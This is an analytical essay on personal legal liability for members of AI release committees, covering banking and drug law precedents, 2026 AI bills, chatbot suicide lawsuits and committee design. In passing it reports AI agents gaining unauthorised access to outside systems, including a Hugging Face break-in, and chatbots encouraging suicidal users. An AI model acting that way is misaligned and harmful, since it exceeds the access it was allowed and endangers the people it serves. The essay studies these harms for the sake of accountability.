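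The early penalties were small. Dotterweich received a fine and 60 days' probation, and Park paid $250. But a first offence carries up to a year in prison, and judges have become more willing to impose prison time. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding. They avoided prison but agreed to pay a combined $34.5 million. In 2011 four executives of Synthes, a medical-device company, were sentenced to five to nine months in prison after the company promoted a bone cement for unapproved surgical uses.

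Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran Quality Egg, whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that health officials estimated had made about 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed against the prison terms, arguing that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. A federal appeals court rejected the appeal in 2016 by two votes to one. One judge in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent, since they had known about salmonella in their barns and had done too little about it. The dissenting judge thought that prison required proof of a guilty mind. It is therefore doubtful whether a court could imprison an officer who had been careful.

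The doctrine also applies only if the company has committed an offence. Congress expressly included responsible corporate officers in the criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act. The food and drug statute covers medical devices, which can include diagnostic software. No comparable federal offence covers the release of a general-purpose AI model.

### Agreeing to a decision that ruins a bank

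The 2008 financial crisis led Britain to write personal liability into law. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". After the bank HBOS collapsed, for instance, the regulator fined only one of its executives.

Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016. Each senior manager of a bank needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area for failing to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. An early version of the law required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament shifted the burden of proof to the regulator before the regime took effect.

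One case under the regime closely resembles a bad release decision. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers could not reach their money. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. Abarca was responsible for managing the supplier that ran the platform, and had not obtained enough assurance that it was ready. TSB's board had approved the move, but the regulator only had to show that Abarca had neglected the work assigned to him, not that he could have changed the board's decision.

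The criminal offence is in section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. A senior manager commits it if all four of these conditions hold:

- The manager takes a decision about how the bank is to carry on its business, agrees to it, or fails to take available steps to prevent it.
- The manager knows at the time that carrying out the decision may cause the bank to fail.
- The manager's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.
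- Carrying out the decision does cause the bank to fail.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. If A to E managed a bank, A would achieve little by arguing that A's vote was unnecessary, because A still agreed to the decision and the prosecution has to connect the bank's failure with that decision, not with A's vote. E would have a good defence if E could do nothing more than vote no. However, the words about failing to prevent a decision could cover a dissenter who had a realistic way to stop it and did not use it, or a manager who abstained.

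The offence has been in force since March 2016, with no known prosecutions. It applies only to banks, building societies and some large investment firms, and few of them have failed since then. Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary failed in 2023, but only because its American parent collapsed. Prosecutors would also have to trace a failure to one decision and prove that the manager had seen the danger. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to loosen parts of the wider regime, such as the rules on certifying less senior staff.

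A similar offence for AI labs would raise the same difficulty about tracing a death to a release, but nobody would need Puppe's test to link the release to A. The offence would also miss many people who influence a release, since an evaluator or a junior member of an advisory group is unlikely to count as a senior manager.

### Directors' duties, indemnity and insurance

In Delaware, directors can be personally liable to their company for failing to oversee it. Under a line of cases that began with *In re Caremark* (1996), shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must show that directors made no attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. The directors must have acted in bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

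The duty of oversight once seemed almost impossible to enforce, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was essential to the company, yet its board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for discussing the subject. In 2021, a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. In 2023, the same court held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of work. An executive in charge of AI safety might therefore owe this duty, but an ordinary employee on a release committee probably would not.

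These claims depend on what the board did to inform itself, so a director can't defeat them by showing that the release had enough votes without theirs. But courts have applied the duty mainly to breaches of the law, and have been reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that turned out badly. A dangerous release that broke no rule might count as such a risk. SB 53 makes a claim somewhat easier, because a board that ignored evidence that the company was violating its own safety framework would be ignoring a breach of the statute.

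The families of dead users cannot sue under this duty unless they own shares, and any damages go to the company. Delaware companies may excuse their directors in advance from paying damages for mere carelessness, and may pay the legal costs of directors and officers who acted in good faith. A company cannot reimburse a director for damages the director owes to the company, but it can buy insurance that covers them. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement of the claim against Boeing's directors.

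An American executive who loses a civil case over an AI model may pay nothing personally, but insurance cannot cover a prison sentence, and policies commonly exclude criminal fines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also forbids firms to pay the penalties it imposes on their staff.

### Whom the AI laws reach

SB 53's penalties are civil, and the large developer pays them. The same is true of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An employee who votes on the company's model is not a developer or provider under these laws, although an individual could in theory be one.

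The responsible corporate officer doctrine does not apply to SB 53, because breaking that statute is not a crime. Another California statute, AB 316, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI did the harm by itself, as Mills (2026) explains in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. Individuals as well as companies might otherwise raise this defence. A could not argue that the model had gone rogue, but could still dispute whether the vote was a cause of the harm.

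General criminal law still applies, and after the Hugging Face break-in the obvious statute to consider was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI's reports would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, who said he would not consider such a charge under the present statute. The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to which this happened could plead ignorance.

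Kajunju's point is stronger against a company than against A, who may not have known about earlier incidents at other labs. In June 2026, the president ordered the Department of Justice to prioritize cases in which people use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. According to Mills, no prosecutor had charged OpenAI by mid-October.

### What the bills of 2026 would change

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, is the proposal that comes closest to filling this gap. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that operators and developers of AI agents could face criminal and civil liability for hacking. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, what the system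 could do.

The developer's standard resembles negligence, which would be a low bar for a serious crime. Two days earlier, Hawley had instead described his plan as liability for "reckless design", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A developer that had never thought about the danger would be less likely to be held liable under a recklessness standard than under one based on what it had reason to know.

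*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that Murphy said executives must face punishment and might even go to jail. Whether the bill would allow this depends on who counts as a developer or an operator. If those terms mean the company, a prosecutor would need another rule, such as complicity or conspiracy, to reach the executive who approved the agent. If they include individuals, A could still question whether A or the committee failed to provide safeguards. The bill would mainly remove the requirement of intentional access, which is a different obstacle from the surplus of votes.

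Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed much harsher penalties. Under their bill, any person who attempts to violate or circumvent its pauses and prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The office compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The full text was not yet public when Sanders announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

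Under Sanders's approach, the prosecution would not have to prove either link in the causal chain, or that anyone died, because the crime would be defying the ban. A committee member who voted to continue forbidden training could still argue that the vote was only preparation, not an attempt, or that the member had misunderstood what the ban covered. Much would depend on the state of mind the bill required, which the summary does not specify. A member who approved a model that the ban allowed would face no liability under it, however harmful the model proved to be.

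Three other bills would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on 4 December:

| Bill | Main control on releases | Where responsibility falls |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test models against federal standards | Developers, including for unintended acts of their models against third parties |
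| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations verify models, with no binding federal safety standards | Developers |

The duties that Hashim and colleagues describe all fall on companies, but they could still affect a case against a committee member. A member who voted to release a model would find it easier to show that the decision was reasonable if the government had already approved the model, and very hard if there had been an order to stop.

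Several narrower proposals also target companies. The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee passed unanimously in April, would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting a duty to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, but had published no text by mid-September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

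A proposal in Florida would cover many more people. According to Forkast, it would apply the state's aiding and abetting law to AI, so that people who own, control, distribute or profit from a system could be guilty of crimes the system helped to commit. This would reach A without any inquiry into the vote, but it might also reach a shareholder who had never heard of the model.

### Lawsuits that name executives

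Ordinary negligence law already allows plaintiffs to sue individuals, without a new law from Congress. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman in a California housing complex put up outdoor lights after a burglary. The board of the owners' association made her disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors personally. It held that directors are not liable merely because of their position, but can be if they authorised or took part in the wrongful conduct, or unreasonably failed to deal with a danger under their control that they knew or should have known about.

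Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, Sam Altman, ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging a defective product, a failure to warn and negligence. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the complaint, OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to a week to launch it before a Google event. It alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time, and that the unnamed employees took part in or authorised the decision to release the model early.

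The Raines are therefore trying to sue a release committee whose members they cannot yet name. A court can help them identify those people through disclosure of documents. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had misused the service and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits, filed that month over four deaths and other harm to users' mental health, also named Altman.

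In such a case, A could argue that the release had more votes than it needed and would have been approved without A's. California juries ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and judges usually tell them that it was not if the same harm would have happened anyway. Judges leave out that instruction when several independent causes would each have been enough alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. A's lawyer could reply that this exception doesn't apply because A's vote, unlike either fire, was not enough alone. If A lost, a jury in a negligence case would have to assign A a percentage of the fault. In California, each defendant pays only that percentage of the damages for grief and similar losses, but defendants remain jointly liable for financial losses.

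Settlements may prevent courts from ever answering such questions. In an earlier case, filed in 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the founders were responsible.

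Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under consumer-protection law. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reported that the suit followed two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the individuals to seek support and that it had cooperated with the police. Florida courts can hold an individual liable for a company's deceptive practices if that person took part in or had some control over them. Because Altman controls OpenAI, meeting that test would be easier than proving he caused a shooting, but the state must still show that the company misled consumers or treated them unfairly.

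### Investigations by the states and in France

The other American investigations are aimed at companies. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI in June, and that New York had served a subpoena for documents on advertising, ways of keeping users engaged, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. A subpoena does not allege wrongdoing, but the internal policies may show who had to approve a product, information that is missing from the Raines' complaint.

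California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began an inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents on 30 September. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models, and any of those organisations might bring a claim of its own. The state has also sued OpenAI and asked for court-ordered changes, as Boone reported. Such an order could affect individuals even though the state sued the company, because officers who know of an injunction against their company and deliberately disobey it can be in contempt of court, which carries fines and sometimes jail. Each release committee member who knew of the order would therefore have a personal reason to vote against a release that skipped a safety check it required.

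French prosecutors have summoned individual executives in an investigation that covers an AI chatbot. The Paris prosecutor's office began investigating the social network X in 2025 and later extended the inquiry to Grok, X's built-in chatbot. The suspected offences include denying crimes against humanity, after Grok produced posts that cast doubt on the Holocaust, and complicity in distributing sexual images of children. Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. Prosecutors also summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews in April as the people who had managed the company in fact and in law. The summonses were not charges, and the suspicion of complicity does not establish that either of them knew about a particular image.

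The prosecutors' interest in who managed X fits a long-standing rule of French criminal law. The head of a business can be guilty of certain regulatory offences committed there, because it was the head's job to prevent them. The head can avoid liability by showing that they delegated this task to someone with the competence, authority and means to carry it out, and that person is then liable instead. The rule does not cover every offence, and complicity still requires proof of intent. Where the rule applies, a chief executive who delegates release decisions to a safety officer also transfers the criminal risk, but only if the officer really has the power to stop a release.

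## How could a committee be designed so that its members can be held to account?

Before anyone is hurt, a lab can decide who votes on a release, who signs it, who has the power to stop it and what staff write down. Clear rules would help an investigator afterwards. They might also prevent some harmful releases, because people behave worse when they think their own choice makes no difference.

### What people do when others share the decision

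Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. 124 of them decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight. If even one member of a group took the money, all eight of its mice died, but only those who had chosen to kill received €10. The mice were real. Laboratories had bred them for research but could not use them, and would otherwise have killed them all. Participants learned this only afterwards.

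Of the people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent chose to kill, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups, and every group lost its mice. The researchers explain this with a model in which a person takes the money if u > p × c, where u is the value of €10 to them, c is the moral cost of the deaths and p is the chance that their choice decides the outcome. The €10 is certain either way, but p is 1 for someone deciding alone and may be close to 0 in a group.

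The participants' expectations fit the model. Of the seventeen group members who predicted that nobody else would take the money, which would make their own choice decisive, only one took it. People may adjust such predictions to excuse what they have done, so the researchers asked 87 outsiders to predict the results of a similar experiment, and their estimates were similar to the participants'. Contrary to the model, about 18 per cent of those who thought their choice had no chance of being decisive still refused the money.

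In a similar experiment, people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. When group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices, 72.1 per cent kept it, and hardly anyone donated after another member had kept the money. Groups became more selfish in a second round, while people deciding alone barely changed. The published version, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), reports the same main findings, but this replication came from the same team as the original.

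In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, two people shared a decision about money, and an unfair division went ahead only if both chose it. Either person could therefore guarantee a fair division, but about 65 per cent of those deciding in pairs chose the unfair one, compared with 26 per cent of people deciding alone. The experiment was small, with about 20 deciders in each condition, but it suggests that giving each committee member a veto may not be enough to prevent a harmful decision.

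Unlike the anonymous participants in these experiments, members of a release committee talk to each other and may later have to explain themselves. But they too can be sure of gaining something by voting yes, such as their colleagues' goodwill, while doubting that their vote will matter.

### Majority, unanimity and vetoes

Requiring all five votes would take away A's plea about surplus votes, but it would also let one mistaken member block a good model. Suppose each member independently approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3. The committee's chances of approving each are then:

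| Yes-votes needed | Safe model approved | Dangerous model approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99.1% | 16.3% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 3.1% |
| Five of five | 59.0% | 0.2% |

Real members influence one another, so the differences would probably be smaller. Requiring four votes looks like a good compromise for users, but A could make the same plea again whenever the vote is 5–0.

Unanimity also changes how members think before they vote. If each of the other four will vote yes with probability 0.9, A's vote decides the outcome with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent under majority rule. But if the others are as likely to vote no as yes, the probability falls to 6 per cent under unanimity and rises to 38 per cent under majority rule. Under unanimity, A can then approve a model carelessly and expect somebody else to object.

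Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described another danger in a 1998 paper on juries. When a verdict must be unanimous, a vote to convict matters only if all the other jurors vote to convict, so a juror with doubts may reason that the others must have seen strong evidence and vote to convict too. A committee member with doubts about a model could reason the same way. To reduce this risk, members should write down their own assessments before they learn what the others think.

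A lab that gives its safety officer a veto also has a reason to appoint someone who will seldom use it. A persistent critic without a veto may do more good than such an officer. The board could reduce this problem by appointing the officer itself and protecting them from dismissal during a fixed term.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 proposed that senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case for a training run, and that any one of them be able to stop the run. A lab could use the same rule for releases.

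### Recorded votes and preserved minutes

An investigator can learn little about fault even from a unanimous vote. OpenAI does not commit to recording how the members of its advisory group differ. If each member had to record their vote, their reasons and the evidence they had read, E could prove that they had objected, and A could not later invent a better reason for approving the model. The committee should collect the votes simultaneously, because people in the charity experiment readily followed a selfish choice they had seen.

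Old messages can be more reliable than memory. Two employees emailed a security warning to OpenAI's executives, which allowed The Straits Times to report it months later. The OpenAI guidelines that 卜 describes require staff to keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do in training, tests and internal use. A lab could preserve its committee's papers in the same way and promise to open them to investigators. American law already punishes people who destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, but that doesn't help investigators if nobody wrote down the committee's reasons.

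Members may speak less freely if they know that an investigator could read the minutes. The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence. In 1993 most members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. In a 2018 paper, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the committee's discussions before and after the change. Inexperienced members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and the benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm from conformity.

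A release committee might become more guarded than the Fed's, because prosecution is more frightening than embarrassment. Korbak and colleagues wrote that unclear rules and rumours about their dismissal were already discouraging open discussion at OpenAI. Keeping the minutes from the public but letting investigators see them would help. A lab could also promise not to punish anyone for raising a doubt that turned out to be wrong. The minutes would be worthless if members moved the real discussion to disappearing messages, so the committee's rules should invalidate any approval whose reasons are not on file.

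### An owner for each claim

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument is made up of smaller claims, such as that the model does not encourage suicide in long conversations, or that staff will notice if it does. A lab can name one person to answer for each claim. A committee alone is not enough, according to *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, because committees exist to deliberate and recommend, and their members usually have full-time jobs elsewhere in the organisation.

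Giving each claim a named owner helps when each member knows only part of the danger, because the owner has to collect everything relevant to that claim. But owners may look only at their own claims, and a danger that nobody listed has no owner, so someone has to answer for the whole argument. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines give this responsibility to the senior leader in charge of the training run, whose performance review takes safety into account. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a report, which the training team has to answer.

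Written statements of responsibilities can help hold individuals to account. *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023) explains that Britain's Senior Managers Regime lists 21 responsibilities, each of which a bank should assign to one individual. Banks also produce a map of their management structure. At a lab, such a map would show who accepts the risk that a chatbot will harm individual users, a question that OpenAI's framework leaves open. Labs reorganise often, so they would need to update the map constantly, and an outdated one could lead an investigator to the wrong person.

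### Signed certificates

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to sign their companies' quarterly and annual reports. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is wilful.

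A similar certificate for a release would make it harder for members to avoid bad news. Each member would sign a statement that they had read the evaluation report and knew of no serious warning missing from it. If a member signed without reading the report, the false statement would be evidence against them.

But a signature does not prove what the signer knew about the contents. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act's certification rules. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

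People may also change their conduct in ways that a certificate does not cover. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. The Act changed many rules at once, so certification may not be the reason. But an executive who had to certify a lab's test results might similarly order fewer tests, so a release certificate should list what the lab did not test.

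### One person who can order a rollback

A committee could give one named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, the power to withdraw a model immediately, while still requiring several people to agree to a release. Nobody could then defend themselves, as B did, by saying that the others would have voted against a rollback.

That person will sometimes withdraw a harmless model, which costs the company money and disrupts customers who depend on it. The person may also hesitate if they expect more criticism for an unnecessary rollback than for waiting another day. The committee could protect anyone who acts in good faith and meet within two days to decide whether to restore the model. It should treat restoring the model as a new release, with the same votes and signatures.

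Some decisions can be automated. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Such a trigger is harder to write for a public chatbot, because people can seldom tell from a report of a suicide what part the model played.

### Did personal accountability change how bankers behave?

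The Senior Managers Regime is the closest large-scale trial of these ideas. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated it after four years. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed saw a positive effect on individual behaviour, and 94 per cent of the senior managers surveyed saw positive changes. But the regulator was asking firms it supervises about a regime it had helped to design. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* points out that the sample was less than a tenth of the industry. The regime also applied to all banks from the same date, so there was no comparable group of banks without it.

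A trade association's survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions, reported by Mondaq, found more caution about risk but less evidence of change among other staff. Some of the senior industry figures interviewed for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) saw more careful decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who consulted lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves.

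None of these studies measured whether banks caused less harm. The threat of punishment was also weak. When Hickman wrote in 2023, regulators had penalised only one person under the regime's conduct rules. Jes Staley was fined a fraction of his yearly pay for trying to identify a whistleblower while he ran Barclays. Hickman allows that penalties may have been rare because people were behaving better. The best-supported finding is that managers kept better records and thought harder about their own part in a decision, which is useful to an investigator even if it prevents little harm.

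### Would the wrong people pay?

A lab that has to name somebody may name a junior employee, such as an engineer who signs for a safeguard that an executive refused to fund. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they hardly control. The British regime addresses this problem by giving the heaviest duties to senior decision-makers. A lab could also require that anyone responsible for a claim have both the authority to delay the release and the budget to test the claim. Executives who rejected a request for more tests would have to sign the refusal.

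Accountability may also make committees too cautious. A member who approves a harmful model may face prosecution, but nobody is likely to prosecute a member who delays a model that would have helped doctors save lives. The bankers' defensive behaviour suggests that this worry is realistic. To discourage excessive caution, the law could punish only people who knowingly took an unreasonable risk or signed something false, and the committee could require reasons for rejecting a model as well as for approving one. Some extra caution may still be worth having, since a lab can release a delayed model later.

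Careful people might refuse to serve if they could be held to account. Six months after Britain's Senior Managers Regime began, banks reported less interest in senior jobs, according to Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016). Eight years after it began, the people Hickman and Brener interviewed generally thought the regime had had little effect on recruitment, though it had deterred some candidates for non-executive posts. AI researchers may be harder to keep than bankers, because they can move to research jobs where they approve nothing. Labs could pay the legal costs of members who acted honestly, which would reassure careful people more than reckless ones.

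### Is it better to make the company pay?

Some economists would rely mainly on company liability. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it knows far more than a prosecutor about which employee was careless. It can also change things that no committee member controls, such as the launch schedule or the number of evaluators.

The weakness of this argument is that a company can do little to punish its own staff. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 1993 that fines or prison for employees can be worthwhile even if the company pays for all the harm, because the harshest punishment a company can impose is usually dismissal. Suppose an executive will get a $1 million bonus for launching early, and the early launch has a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The company's expected liability is $200 million. If losing the job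 would cost the executive $10 million, the executive's expected loss is only $200,000, which is less than the bonus.

A company could withhold an executive's bonus for several years, but that executive may help set the bonuses. Company liability also stops working once the harm exceeds what the company owns, which could happen in the kind of disaster that safety frameworks describe.

Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues for personal liability from his experience as co-founder of a company that sells hair-growth supplements. He now invests in Anthropic and xAI. He thinks personal liability makes executives worry about risks that a testing checklist has missed. He would punish only conduct such as releasing a system despite known serious risks or hiding problems from regulators. One founder's account is weak evidence that liability works, but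 these limits would partly address the objection about excessive caution.

The two kinds of liability can work together. The PRA found that most people it consulted saw individual accountability and the board's collective responsibility as complementary. A lab could compensate the family of everyone its model had harmed, while individuals answered for what they had known, signed or ignored.

### The five-member committee, redesigned

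Suppose the lab gives each member a written responsibility. Member A chairs the committee and certifies that its file is complete and includes any unresolved warnings and untested dangers. B is responsible for the claim that the tests covered the likely harms, and C for the claim that the safeguards work. D watches for harm after release and can order a rollback without the others' approval. The board appoints E, from outside the product team, to write the case against each release. All five record their assessments before the discussion and vote at the same time.

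A release needs five yes votes. If only one member objects, the chief executive may override the objection by signing a written answer to it, which goes to the board. Two objections stop the release.

A, B, C and D again vote yes, and E objects because the model encouraged suicidal users in several tests. The chief executive overrides E. One user dies on 1 March and another on 1 April.

A can no longer argue that the motion would have passed anyway. If A had voted no, there would have been two objections, and the chief executive could not have overridden them. The same is true of B, C and D. The release also needed the chief executive's signature, so all five people who approved it made a difference even under the but-for test. If E had also voted yes, A could still have argued that the chief executive would have overridden a lone objection. But that argument would rely on an override that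 never happened, and an investigator could check how the chief executive had treated earlier objections.

The file would also give an investigator evidence about what each person knew and did:

| Person | What the file contains | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|---|
| A | Certificate that the file was complete | Whether A left out a warning |
| B | Signed claim about the tests, with the results | Whether B knew that the tests had missed or found a danger |
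| C | Signed claim about the safeguards | Whether C checked them against the failures E described |
| D | Incident reports with the time D opened each one | When D learned of the first death and how D responded |
| E | Written objection | What E warned about, and who read it |
| Chief executive | Signed answer to E | Why the chief executive accepted the risk |

Suppose the file shows that B cancelled the tests of long conversations but signed a statement that they were complete. C relied on B's signature and had no reason to doubt it. A knew about the cancellation and left it out of the certificate. The chief executive answered E's objection with one sentence that mentioned only the launch date. An investigator would have a strong case that A and B had made false statements and that the chief executive had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. The case against C would be much weaker, although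 C's vote was just as necessary to the release.

D opened the report of the first death on 1 March and decided to wait for the committee's next monthly meeting. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the model contributed to the second death and that a rollback would have prevented it. But D could not argue that the other members would have refused a rollback, because D did not need their votes to order one.
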